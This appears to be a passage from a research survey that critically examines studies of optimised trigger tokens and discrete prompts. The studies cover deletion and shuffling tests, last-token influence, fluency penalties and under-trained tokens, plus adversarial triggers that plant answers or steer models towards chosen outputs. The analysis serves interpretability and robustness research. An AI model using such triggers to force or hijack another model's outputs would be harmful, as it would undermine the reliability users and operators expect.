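The studies so far mostly measured the effect on one output or on outputs similar to those of one prompt. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy over a whole task. They used AutoPrompt to find ten trigger tokens that help RoBERTa-large, a masked model, classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They ran the search on four samples of 200 training examples and averaged the results.

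With all ten tokens, accuracy on a dataset called CommitmentBank was 68.3%. The researchers then deleted up to seven tokens, either at random or in a block from the front or back of the prompt:

| Tokens deleted | One | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.7% | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| From the front | 62.1% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| From the back | 62.9% | 55.8% | 51.3% |

The 56.7% accuracy for one random deletion looks wrong. When the researchers deleted each token separately, accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 65.6% and averaged 62.9%. Random single deletions should average about the same, so the 56.7% may be an error or come from a difference in procedure.

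The other results suggest that the tokens' effects overlap. Deleting each of the first seven tokens separately lowers accuracy by 2.7 to 8.9 percentage points, and these losses total about 38 points. Deleting all seven together lowers accuracy by only 10.7 points. If the losses had added up, accuracy would have fallen to about 30%, which is worse than picking one of the three labels at random.

This pattern would appear if the tokens could stand in for one another. It would also appear if accuracy had a floor, since a model can still label some pairs correctly with a bad prompt. Testing with no trigger tokens would help separate these explanations, but the researchers stopped at seven deletions.

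Results from a second dataset, MNLI, are even harder to interpret. Deleting the last five tokens lowered accuracy from 37.7% to 35.7%, while random guessing among three equally common labels would give about 33%. The full prompt did little better than chance, so accuracy had little room to fall even if the deleted tokens mattered.

In their abstract, Ishibashi and colleagues describe the prompts as "highly sensitive" to deletion, but in their conclusion they describe them as "relatively robust" to it. Either description could fit, depending on the dataset.

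For comparison, they also deleted all three tokens of a handwritten prompt, and accuracy on CommitmentBank fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%. But they had trained the whole model on the task with this prompt, whereas AutoPrompt leaves the model unchanged. The trained model could evidently do the task without the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about whether natural wording is more robust.

### Nonsense left over from sensible text

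Feng and colleagues' experiments show that the tokens left after pruning are not always the meaningful part of a prompt, even in ordinary English.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" repeatedly removed the least important word from a question for as long as the model gave the same answer, leaving the accompanying passage intact. In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

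The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words. Human readers who saw the original questions scored 80.6 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, while those who saw the shortened questions scored 31.7. Readers had little preference between the shortened questions and versions cut to the same length at random.

The original questions were meaningful, so an unreadable remainder is weak evidence that a trigger has no readable content. A relevant word that remains after pruning, such as "critics" in the film example, is somewhat better evidence that the trigger does have readable content, because pruning doesn't select for words that people find meaningful.

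A word may also have low importance because the model wrongly ignores it. When Feng and colleagues shortened the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", they removed "Broncos" first. The model's answer didn't change, although a person would need the name to answer because the passage described where two teams had stayed and practised.

Feng and colleagues think this happens because the models are overconfident about incomplete text. They trained the models further to be uncertain about these shortened inputs. After this training, the shortened questions averaged about five words instead of 2.3, while accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same. The number of words a model needs therefore depends partly on whether it was trained to handle missing words.

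The models in these experiments were older classifiers, and they still received the passage after nearly all of the question was removed. A language model given only an optimised prompt has no passage, so shortening the prompt that much might change its output.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Deleting a token may produce a text unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) discusses an earlier argument by Hooker and colleagues that a fall in performance is then ambiguous, because either the missing information or the unfamiliar input could have caused it.

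Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity about a particular model, since the change to the input caused the change in its prediction. Their own concern is that people expect the resulting importance score to reflect what the model has learned about a word, but on inputs unlike its training data, the model's behaviour may depend heavily on accidents such as its random initial weights.

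They give the example of a model that learns whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token, a special symbol for a blank. The score then depends on the model's prediction for the mask token alone. Because that token never appeared in the sentiment training, the model had no chance to learn a sensible answer for it.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Removing the same words lowered accuracy by different amounts depending on the method. On film reviews, RoBERTa lost up to 4.7 percentage points more accuracy when they deleted words than when they left the words in place but stopped the model from attending to them. Also training BERT on incomplete texts made it up to 22.9 points more accurate on such texts, and the differences between methods almost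 disappeared.

Some of the damage in the original tests must therefore have come from unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues recommend the mask token as one of the better replacements for models without this extra training, but that advice doesn't apply to the "unknown" marker in the evil-twins experiment. The mask token appears constantly in the initial training of BERT and RoBERTa, whereas autoregressive models get no comparable training on the marker. Trying thousands of ordinary tokens, as Rakotonirina and colleagues did, at least prevents one strange symbol from determining the result.

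The objection applies less clearly to trigger tokens, because an optimised prompt is already unlike the training data. Removing a word may therefore make it only slightly stranger, whereas the same change can make a fluent sentence much stranger. If unfamiliarity caused most of the damage, these tests should degrade natural prompts more than optimised ones, but Melamed and colleagues and Rakotonirina and colleagues both found the opposite.

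## Where in the prompt the influential tokens sit

In an autoregressive model, the last token of a prompt usually has the most influence on the output. Rakotonirina and colleagues could hardly ever delete or replace the last token of their optimised prompts without changing the continuation, and most replacements produced a very different text. The other tokens were also harder to delete or replace the closer they were to the end.

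### Why the last position is special

These models keep a list of numbers for every token in the prompt. The list begins as the token's embedding, and each layer of the network adds something to it. The model then predicts the next token from the finished list at the last position:

finished list = embedding of the last token + the additions from every layer

The last token is part of this sum from the start, while earlier tokens can affect the sum only through attention, which carries information from their positions to the last one.

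This direct route matters most for the first token of the continuation, because that token then occupies the last position. But a different first token can ruin the rest of the continuation, since the model chooses each later token to fit the ones before. If "brother" replaces "decides" in "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", the model is unlikely to begin with "to", so it may never mention the sale of the painting, even if the rest of the prompt still suggests it.

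The pruning and replacement tests may therefore exaggerate how much the last token contributes to the rest of the text. To test this, one could replace the last token, supply the first word of the original continuation, and see whether the model generates the rest.

### The join between prompt and continuation

Many of the last tokens look like natural lead-ins to the text that follows. To test this, Rakotonirina and colleagues counted how often pairs of adjacent tokens (bigrams) occur in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. Most pairs inside the optimised prompts never occur there, but the pair that joins the prompt to its continuation tends to be about as common as a pair in ordinary text.

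Some of the targets show how closely the search can imitate the original join:

| End of the original passage | End of the optimised prompt | Start of the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| "the body's immune cells to" | "they" | "attack the body's own tissues" |
| "through life as her" | "Julies" | "parents are going through a divorce" |
| "wrote," and an opening quotation mark | an opening quotation mark | "The film is a mess" |

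"They", like "to", can come before "attack", and "Julies" looks like "Julie's" without the apostrophe. In the film example, the search produced the same final token as the human writer.

We would partly expect a common pair at the join between prompt and continuation. The continuation was fixed in advance, so the search had to find a last prompt token that makes the continuation's first token likely, and a model trained on the Pile will give higher probability to pairs that are common in the Pile. But if a garbled prompt could force any word to follow any other, the join might have been as strange as the rest of the prompt. At least at the join, the prompts seem to rely on what the model learned from ordinary text.

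The join may reveal little about the subject, though. "Decides" often comes before "to", whatever the person decides, and "coincide" before "with". Other last tokens are more specific, such as "metropolitan" before "area". Counting bigrams does not distinguish between the two kinds.

### How a continuation begins and what it is about

The replacement experiment contains some evidence that different tokens control the beginning and the subject. Rakotonirina and colleagues list five randomly chosen cases in which replacing a token before the last one changed the continuation a lot. In all five, the first word of the continuation stayed the same. These are three of them:

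| Last token | Original continuation | Continuation after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| technical | skills to protect herself and others | skills to protect the user from harm |
| warranted | the establishment of a police force | the appointment of a police magistrate |
| decides | to sell it to pay off her debts | to take a break from her work and go for a walk |

The last token seems to determine how the sentence starts, while the earlier tokens help determine what it says. Five cases are too few to establish this, especially since words like "the" and "to" are common. The researchers could easily check it by counting how often the first word stays the same across all their replacements.

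If the pattern holds, a reader who sees only the end of a prompt could often guess the grammar of the next few words but not their content. To learn what the text is about, the reader would have to look further back, where key tokens with few substitutes are mixed with fillers.

### Influence ranks across 18 models

In 2025, Melamed and colleagues studied many more models: 17 open ones from the Gemma, Llama, Pythia, Qwen and SmolLM families and the small model trained on children's stories. They ranked the tokens of each optimised prompt by influence score and compared tokens of the same rank across prompts.

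The top-ranked token had a far larger effect than the others. Some gap is inevitable, because the highest score in any list exceeds the rest, but the published examples suggest that it can be very wide:

| Model and prompt | Last token and its score | Next most influential token and its score |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, natural ("Tom was nice…") | full stop, 14.80 | Tom, 7.65 |
| Stories, optimised | full stop, 16.23 | Bee, 2.75 |
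| Stories, natural ("Bob proudly showed…") | full stop, 17.82 | Bob, 1.07 |
| Stories, optimised | exclamation mark, 14.04 | Timothy, 2.55 |
| Pythia-1.4B, natural ("Construct a web address…") | full stop, 4.00 | Construct, 2.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B, optimised | "?).", 3.68 | URL, 2.65 |
| Pythia-1.4B, natural ("At around 10:30 a.m.,") | ".,", 7.83 | m, 1.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B, optimised | "$),", 2.78 | detectives, 1.27 |

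In the optimised prompt that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw", removing the full stop makes a typical sampled text about 11 million (e^16.23) times less probable, while removing "Bee" makes it about 16 times less probable. The gap is much smaller in the Pythia examples, where "URL" scores nearly three-quarters as high as the final punctuation.

In all four prompts for the stories model, the next most influential token is the first word. It may matter because children's stories often open with the main character's name, or because the model gives special weight to the first position. Replacing it with another name would help distinguish these explanations.

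Melamed and colleagues also used a program to label each token's part of speech. In the base models, the top-ranked token was most often punctuation, and nouns were most common at every other rank. In the instruction-tuned models, nouns were most common at every rank.

The finding about nouns is hard to interpret. Nouns may simply be the most common class in the prompts, and would then lead at most ranks even if they had no special influence. The labelling program was also designed for sentences, and may label unfamiliar fragments as nouns by default. Comparing the share of nouns at each rank with their share of all tokens would be more informative.

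### Natural prompts have the same pattern

The last token has the most influence in ordinary prompts too. Melamed and colleagues found a similar drop in influence after the top-ranked token and reliance on punctuation and nouns. When Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned and replaced tokens in their Wikipedia passages, the last token stood out even more in the pruning results than it had in the optimised prompts.

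The last position would probably matter in any string, so an influential last token isn't evidence that a prompt is readable or that it works in an unnatural way. The evidence for readability at the end of a prompt comes from the bigram test, which shows that the particular token there suits the text that follows.

### Separating influence from meaning

A full stop can have a very high influence score without carrying any information about the topic. It marks the end of a sentence, so the model begins a new one. Without it, the model is likely to continue the old sentence, and every sampled text that starts with a new sentence becomes much less probable.

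The influence score combines this effect with any change of subject. For a sampled text d, with tokens d₁, d₂ and so on, the score averages the following difference, where p₋ᵢ is the prompt without token i:

log P(d | p) − log P(d | p₋ᵢ) = [log P(d₁ | p) − log P(d₁ | p₋ᵢ)] + the same difference for each later token, given the tokens before it

The term in square brackets measures how well the text still begins, and the later terms measure how well it still continues. In this invented example, the prompt is "The dog slept." and the outputs are short stories about the dog:

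| Token removed | Change at the first token | Change at all later tokens | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| dog | 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The full stop ranks first overall, but "dog" has almost four times as much effect on the rest of the story. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the prompt works mainly because of its punctuation.

Researchers could split the published scores in this way without running the models again if they kept each token's probability. Even the later terms don't measure meaning directly, since they also include changes in style and phrasing. A more direct test would be to ask people, or another model, whether the outputs are still about the same subject after a deletion.

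### Shuffling the tokens

If the last token matters mostly because of its position and the others act as keywords, reordering the others should have little effect. Rakotonirina and colleagues expected this result. They shuffled each pruned prompt ten times and used BLEU to compare the new continuations with the original.

Shuffling every token gave an average BLEU of 0.03, and shuffling all but the last gave 0.06. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are close to zero, so the order of the earlier tokens evidently matters too.

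One possible reason is that some neighbouring tokens belong together. Many words consist of several tokens, which a shuffle can separate. The researchers looked at token pairs in the optimised prompts that occur in the Pile in at least one order. The prompt used the more common order in 60.5% of these cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance, which suggests weak local order. Shuffling whole words or short phrases would show whether broken words account for most of the damage.

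BLEU also penalizes changes in wording heavily. When "the appointment of a police magistrate" replaced "the establishment of a police force", the score was only 0.19, although both phrases concern the founding or staffing of a police service. The continuation of a shuffled prompt could therefore keep the same subject and still score near zero. When the last token stayed in place, the standard deviation was 0.11, almost twice the average, so some shuffled prompts must have kept much more of their original continuation than others.

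Natural prompts did no better, with average scores of 0.02 after a full shuffle and 0.03 with the last token fixed. All these scores are too low to show whether natural or optimised prompts depend more on order.

### Order sensitivity in different models

In the evil-twins paper, Melamed and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt with a more sensitive measure. They shuffled a natural prompt and its twin, and calculated how far each had moved from its own original outputs in KL divergence. They counted the natural prompt as more sensitive to order if it moved further than the twin in more than half of the trials. With 100 pairs for each model, the results were:

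| Model | Starting point of the search | Natural prompts more sensitive than their twins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (seven sizes) | arbitrary tokens | 100% | from 95% or 96% to 100% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-4's suggestion | 97% | 92% to 99% |
| Gemma-2B | arbitrary tokens | 63% | 52% to 71% |
| Gemma-2B | GPT-4's suggestion | 84% | 74% to 89% |
| Vicuna-7B | arbitrary tokens | 52% | 42% to 62% |
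| Vicuna-7B | GPT-4's suggestion | 39% | 29% to 48% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4's suggestion | 25% | 17% to 33% |

Shuffling almost always damaged the natural prompt more than its twin for Pythia, but usually damaged the twin more for Mistral. The researchers report no significant difference for Vicuna. That holds for searches that began with arbitrary tokens, but the interval for the other searches lies entirely below 50%, so those twins seem slightly more sensitive to order than the natural prompts.

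The starting point can't explain the whole pattern, because beginning with GPT-4's suggestion lowered the percentage for Vicuna but raised it for Gemma. Training could be another explanation, since Pythia and Phi-2 are base models and the other three are instruction-tuned. The quality of the twins may also contribute. The Pythia twins were poor copies of their originals, judging by their divergences in the transfer experiment, and shuffling may weaken a prompt less when its effect is already vague.

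Even a clear result on order sensitivity wouldn't settle whether the tokens are readable. High sensitivity could come from grammar, from words split across tokens, or from an arbitrary code, such as a password that fails if two characters are swapped. Low sensitivity wouldn't rule out readability either, because a list of keywords makes sense in almost any order.

### Models that read in both directions

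A masked model uses the text on both sides of a blank, so the end of the prompt has no special role in the calculation. The experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues fit this expectation. They gave RoBERTa-large a premise, a blank for the label, ten trigger tokens and a hypothesis, in that order. All the triggers came after the blank, where an autoregressive model could not use them to predict the label.

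On CommitmentBank, deleting the first trigger token, next to the blank, or the last one did about as much harm as deleting an average one. Deleting the fourth did the most harm, and deleting the fifth or sixth did the least. The accuracies of the individual prompts imply a test set of only 56 sentence pairs, so even the gap between these extremes, about six percentage points, amounts to only between three and four pairs per prompt.

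The order of the trigger tokens still mattered. When Ishibashi and colleagues shuffled them, average accuracy on CommitmentBank fell from 68.3% to 54.2%, about as low as when they deleted seven tokens at random. Accuracy also tended to fall further the more the new order differed from the original. So a prompt can be sensitive to token order without having a special last token.

They contrast this with a handwritten prompt, for which shuffling lowered accuracy only from 95.1% to 92.7%. But the handwritten part of that prompt is just a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma, so the result is weak evidence about word order in natural language.

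In prompts for fact retrieval, the trigger tokens come just before the blank, and some of the prompts end in a natural lead-in. Ishibashi and colleagues reproduce an AutoPrompt example for a person's profession that ends with "musician turned", and another example that ends with "former". A prompt for musical genre ends with "acid", which could lead to "acid jazz". The useful position may therefore be the one next to the prediction, which in an autoregressive model is always the end of the prompt.

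This idea doesn't explain why the token next to the blank had no special role on CommitmentBank. However, the search had selected strange label words for that task, including years such as "1890" for entailment and "Boolean" for neutral. It is hard to think of a phrase that would lead naturally into such words. Deleting tokens by position in the fact-retrieval prompts would be a better test, but it would need to cover many relations, since it is easy to find a few suggestive endings just by reading the prompts.

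### Order and placement in reading comprehension

Wallace and colleagues also tested the order and placement of their question-answering triggers on BiDAF. They kept the planted answer intact and shuffled the words around it ten times. Separately, they moved the whole trigger from the front of the passage to the end. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model chose the planted answer:

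| Question type | Original trigger | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best | Moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 37.4% |
| Who | 34.4% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| When | 39.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 13.9% |
| Where | 42.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 31.6% |

For "who", "when" and "where" questions, the best shuffle worked nearly as well as the original, so several orders can be effective. For "why" questions, every shuffle did badly. The "why" trigger has "because" and a colon immediately before the planted answer, and a shuffle will usually move at least one of them. "Because" is also the word most typical of the text before real answers to "why" questions, so its position next to the answer probably matters.

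Moving the whole trigger keeps these neighbours together. The "why" trigger worked slightly better at the end of the passage than at the front, but the others got worse, especially those for "who" and "when". Some loss is unsurprising, since the search had optimised all of them for the front. For this model, too, a word's position relative to the answer can matter more than its position in the whole text.

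### When a chat template follows the prompt

Most people use language models through chat programs, which put the user's message inside a fixed template. The template typically adds a marker after the message to show that the assistant's answer comes next. The last token before the answer is then part of the template, so a search that edits only the user's message can't change it.

The last trigger token should matter less in this setting, because it no longer contributes its embedding directly to the first prediction and the template already indicates that the message is over and an answer should begin. A final full stop would have less effect, and the search would be less likely to end on a natural lead-in.

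Some published results fit this prediction. Melamed and colleagues kept Vicuna's template in place during their searches, and the resulting twins often end in fragments with no obvious link to the start of an answer, such as "waysierno" and "stars efect". The optimised prompts for Pythia, which had no template, more often end with words like "decides" or "during". But the targets were also very different, since the Vicuna searches targeted answers to instructions and the Pythia searches targeted the next words of an unfinished sentence.

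In instruction-tuned models, nouns displaced punctuation at the top rank. This result supports the same conclusion if Melamed and colleagues used templates for those models, but their paper does not specify whether they did. If they did not, the difference would have to come from the instruction training itself.

Rakotonirina and colleagues included one instruction-tuned model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, and report that its results were similar to the base models'. Keeping the last token in place raised its average BLEU after shuffling from 0.01 to 0.02 for optimised prompts, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference for natural prompts was not significant. But they don't mention a chat template, and their targets were continuations of Wikipedia passages, so they probably tested only the effect of instruction training.

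The last-token finding is therefore well supported for autoregressive models that continue a text directly, but uncertain when the same models use a chat template. For a fair test, researchers could search for triggers on one model with and without its template, using the same targets, and then replace the trigger token at each position. If the template takes over the role of the last token, the final trigger token should have many more working substitutes when the template is present.

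## Whether readability comes from the model or from the way the search was set up

Before a search begins, people choose the chat template, how many positions to fill, what text to start from, which tokens to allow and whether to penalise unnatural text. Each choice can make the triggers for the same model look more or less meaningful.

### Starting text and number of positions

In the evil-twins paper, Melamed and colleagues ran four versions of their search on the same 100 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts for which each version came closer to the original than two alternatives did, with ties counting as half:

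| Version of the search | Closer than GPT-4's suggestion | Closer than the plain search from GPT-4's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| From arbitrary tokens | 54% | 10% |
| From GPT-4's suggestion | 92% | – |
| The same, with a fluency penalty | 81% | 30% |
| The same, with a smaller vocabulary | 94% | 56% |

Starting from GPT-4's suggestion clearly improved the match. It also supplied readable words, which can remain after the search even if they contribute little to the match. For "I started eating healthier", GPT-4 suggested "Explain how you made improvements to your eating habits." The search kept the last six words and ended at a divergence of 23.9. The search from arbitrary tokens, which had no such phrase, ended at nearly the same divergence, 23.8.

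The number of token positions may explain part of the improvement. When the original prompt is long, the published results of searches that started from arbitrary tokens look much shorter than the others, so those searches had fewer positions to work with. Melamed and colleagues suggest letting future searches change the number of positions by inserting and deleting tokens.

Readable words are better evidence about the model when the search began from arbitrary tokens, and some searches of this kind produced them. The result for "When were atomic weapons first used?" includes "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and the beginning of the Russian for "used". The result for "Give 5 examples of common family values" includes "family principles common", and the result for a prompt about regular listening includes "usual". "Principles" and "usual" are related to the original prompts in meaning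 but not in form, and they cannot have come from the starting text.

These cases are hand-picked, and the matches were rough, with divergences between 7.5 and 13.5. The result for the saying about the waves and the hand of God contains little that a reader could use besides the word "phrase", and it was a very poor match, with a divergence of 36.8.

### Limiting the vocabulary

To shrink the vocabulary, Melamed and colleagues tokenised a collection of English text and barred every token that didn't occur in it. This removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens and made no significant difference to the match. The restricted search won 56% of the comparisons, and a fair coin lands heads at least 56 times in 100 flips about 14% of the time.

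The search evidently worked without the special characters and most of the foreign fragments that make evil twins look strange, so their presence in an unrestricted trigger is weak evidence that the model treats them specially. But the restricted prompts weren't sentences either. One for eco-friendly cities begins "conserplaninger eco'(friendly". Restricting the search this way can also remove translations that some readers would understand, such as the Hungarian "két".

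Changing the tokeniser can also make triggers look more readable. Melamed and colleagues gave their 2025 stories model a vocabulary of whole words so that they could interpret each token directly. The trigger "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" consists entirely of English words, but it is no easier to understand as a prompt for a story about Tom, so the share of real words in a trigger is a poor measure of its readability.

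### Penalising unnatural text

A fluency penalty restores the term that the usual loss leaves out, the probability of the prompt itself. For n sampled documents d₁ to dₙ, the penalised loss is

loss(p) = −(1/n) × [log P(d₁ | p) + … + log P(dₙ | p)] − γ log P(p)

The weight γ controls how strongly the search penalises unnatural text. At γ = 0 the search ignores fluency, and with one document and γ = 1 the formula matches the Bayes' rule version from *BayesPrompt*. The evil-twins paper prints a plus sign before γ, but because the search minimises this loss, a plus sign would reward improbable prompts. The sign is presumably a typo, since prompts found with the penalty had fewer strange tokens.

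Melamed and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 1 and chose 0.05 for the main comparison. At that weight, a prompt with a document loss one unit higher scores better overall only if its log-probability is more than 20 units higher, which makes it at least 485 million times as probable as text. Suppose a garbled prompt has an average document loss of 100 and a log-probability of −120, for a total of 100 + 0.05 × 120 = 106. A fluent prompt with a log-probability of −40 has a lower, and therefore better, total if its document loss is 103 (total 105) but not if it is 105 (total 107).

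The penalised search matched the original better than the unpenalised one for only 30% of prompts. Some loss was almost inevitable, because adding a second aim can't improve the best possible result on the first. Individual examples can suggest the opposite because the two searches started from different random choices among GPT-4's suggestions. For the atomic weapons prompt, the penalised search started at 6.3 and reached 0.7, while the unpenalised one started at 28.3 and reached 4.4.

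Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, found that a light penalty improved performance. They searched for ten-token prompts that help GPT-2 large classify texts. Their method moves each token's embedding along the gradient, adds random noise that shrinks over time, and replaces the result with the nearest real token. In their version the two weights add up to 1, and the fluency weight here is 0.003:

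| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Log-perplexity without | Log-perplexity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.6% | 88.9% | 13.8 | 9.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 75.3% | 86.4% | 14.3 | 10.4 |
| News topics | 74.6% | 76.4% | 15.0 | 10.1 |

The results are compatible because the studies measured success differently. An evil twin has to reproduce particular documents, but a classification prompt has to work on many texts, so a penalty may help by keeping the search from overfitting to its training examples. Shi and colleagues also reported the best of five penalty weights, which favours the penalised version.

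These prompts were still far from natural. If their log perplexity of 9.9 uses natural logarithms, it corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 19,000, not far below the 30,300 that *Unnatural language processing* reports for AutoPrompt's trigger tokens on a different model. So the gain in accuracy isn't evidence that readable prompts work better than garbled ones.

Some of Shi and colleagues' five-token prompts were much more fluent:

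| Task | Prompt | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | none | 66.5% | – |
| Film reviews | unpenalised, including "disgusting" and "Rated" | 87.6% | over 1,000,000 |
| Film reviews | Kubrick, "The Shining | 87.5% | 13.1 |
| News topics | none | 49.7% | – |
| News topics | EStreamFramenetflixnetflixobookgenre | 69.3% | over 100,000 |
| News topics | netflix/genre/netflix | 71.1% | 281 |
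| News topics | pmwiki.php/main/Superhero | 65.0% | 2.4 |

On film reviews, the title of a Kubrick film works as well as gibberish does, so the effect doesn't require garbled text. But the title contains no instruction. Shi and colleagues argue that effective prompts are related to the subject and also correct the model's bias towards certain labels. They measure this bias by the entropy of the labels when the input is a neutral phrase such as "This is a movie review". An 80/20 split between "positive" and "negative" has an entropy of 0.50, and an even split has an entropy of 0.69. Effective prompts tended to have higher entropy than empty or handwritten ones.

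This would explain why "disappointing" is a good prompt for classifying film reviews in general. A reader would probably take it as a comment on the film, but its main effect may be to offset a bias toward the positive label. The evidence is correlational, but it shows how someone could understand every word of a trigger and still misjudge what it does.

The lowest perplexity in the table belongs to part of a web address, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee readable prose either. The penalty favours text that a model can predict easily, so the choice of that model also matters. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024), which describes a search for text that activates a chosen internal feature, reports that using a larger model to measure fluency made the results easier for people to understand. Part of their readability therefore came from the model used to measure fluency, which need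 not be the model under study. The paper recommends looking at the whole trade-off between fluency and effect, which is more informative than a result at one penalty weight.

### The pull towards rare tokens

Melamed and colleagues (2025) checked how often the tokens in natural and optimised prompts occur in the training data of the stories model and Pythia-1.4B. The tokens in the optimised prompts were rarer and more evenly distributed. They measured evenness by normalised entropy, which is the entropy of the token frequencies divided by its largest possible value. It is 1 if every token appears equally often, and about 0.68 if one of four tokens makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each.

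Normalised entropy was 0.8968 for optimised prompts and 0.7102 for natural ones in the stories model, and 0.9338 and 0.7988 respectively in Pythia. Natural text scores lower because it repeats a few common words and punctuation marks.

Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignored frequency would also produce rare tokens and an even spread. The results may reflect only the lack of a reward for common words. Comparing the optimised prompts with random draws from the vocabulary would show whether the search favours rare tokens.

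Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and so give a stronger signal during the search, but they don't test this. The idea draws on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023). Rumbelow and Watkins came across a group of strange tokens while developing a way to generate prompts. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of them, "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

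Rumbelow and Watkins think such tokens entered the vocabulary from web pages, game logs and online shops that the model's training text mostly left out, so the model would have had little chance to learn how to use them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls these tokens "under-trained" and uses "untrained" only for those that clearly never occurred in the training data. It presents automatic ways to find both kinds in many open models.

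Rumbelow and Watkins found that many of the strange tokens have embeddings very close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, which counts against the hypothesis, at least for greedy coordinate gradient. The dot products of these embeddings with the gradient are also close to average, so the tokens would seldom reach a shortlist of the best few hundred.

Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding the same few tokens when they looked for the one nearest to the centre of each group of related tokens. A method that moves embeddings freely and then rounds to the nearest token could easily select these tokens too. "EStreamFrame" is on their list, and it is also the first token of Shi and colleagues' unpenalised news prompt. It may be there because of the rounding, in which case it would be a mistake to look for its connection to news.

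Some odd fragments are not under-trained. ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics" and "ignty" as "sovereignty", so it had evidently learned which words these fragments belong to. A fragment that looks like noise in a trigger could therefore stand for a whole word.

The number of under-trained tokens also depends on the tokeniser. *MUTANT* (2025) compared models trained with two tokenisers that shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. The remaining 10% was multi-word units in one and more word pieces in the other. Tokens were counted as under-trained if their embeddings were close to those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. The model with multi-word units had far fewer under-trained tokens. Running the same trigger search on both models would show how much of the gibberish comes from the tokeniser.

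### Readable edits that work by shortcuts

Even when a trigger contains relevant words, a reader can be wrong about why they work. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested searches that could change only one sentence of a short story to make the model prefer a target word over the natural continuation. In a story about a hiker, the search from *Fluent dreaming for language models*, which includes a fluency penalty, produced "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." This made "injured" more likely than "triumphant", for an obvious reason.

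In another story, economists assess a politician's healthcare plan and find it "sound". The target word was "rash", and the search produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a rash, so the edit makes the word more likely through its medical sense, although the story calls for the sense of "reckless". A test based on word vectors could count "shingles" as a success because it is related to "rash". A person who saw only the edit would probably expect a story about illness.

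Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories by hand to see how common such shortcuts were. The penalised search and greedy coordinate gradient, which has no penalty, each inserted the target word itself in 8 of the 20. Double meanings were rare, appearing once with the penalised search and twice with greedy coordinate gradient. The penalised search also reversed the sense of a sentence once with a conjunction. Adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm made "vulnerable" more likely than "secure".

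Copying the target word is the plainest kind of lexical relation. It shows that the model tends to repeat words, but gives little evidence about whether the model understood the story. Graham and colleagues propose filtering out such candidates during the search, but filtering also changes how readable the results look, as blocking words did in the early trigger studies.

The penalty can also fail because the search changes one token at a time. Moving from one fluent sentence to another often requires changing several tokens together, and each intermediate version may be worse than the first. In a variant of the method, GPT-4o rewrote the candidates every 50 rounds to get around this problem. This variant beat the ordinary penalised search on 68.8% of the stories when both had to stay within a normal range of fluency, and it inserted the target word in only 2 of the 20 inspected stories.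 But GPT-4o supplied some of the readable wording, which makes that wording weaker evidence about the model under study.

### Coherent prompts about something else

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, looked for fluent prompts that have nothing to do with the task. A language model wrote 24 instructions about rituals, night watches and similar subjects, and a filter rejected any that contained banned words, such as "calculate" for maths problems. The researchers tested the rest on training questions, had the language model vary the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. The search used no gradients, so these aren't trigger tokens in the usual sense, but the experiment does test whether fluent wording reveals a prompt's effect.

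On the largest of four models, Qwen3.5-27B, the selected unrelated prompts averaged 73.2% across seven sets of questions. Prompts from PromptWizard, a program that tunes instructions for each task, averaged 68.0%, and the best general-purpose prompt averaged 60.1%. On the three smaller models, the selected unrelated prompts did slightly worse than the best alternative.

The prompts also had to tell the model to answer directly and in a fixed format, which is relevant to any task. Batorski and colleagues examined the parts of a prompt in only one case, a set of murder mysteries given to the smallest model. A prompt that specified only the format scored close to chance, and adding a duty, a tone of voice and a role improved accuracy considerably.

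Their other experiments steered models towards particular answers. On difficult science questions, the selected prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to choose the first answer. But the language model that wrote these prompts was given suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path". A person could easily read that as a hint to pick the first option, so the prompts were related to the target answer even though they had nothing to do with science.

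The similarity test has the same limitation. Batorski and colleagues compared embeddings and found that their prompts were about as far from the task descriptions as random text was, but they didn't compare the prompts with descriptions of the intended behaviour.

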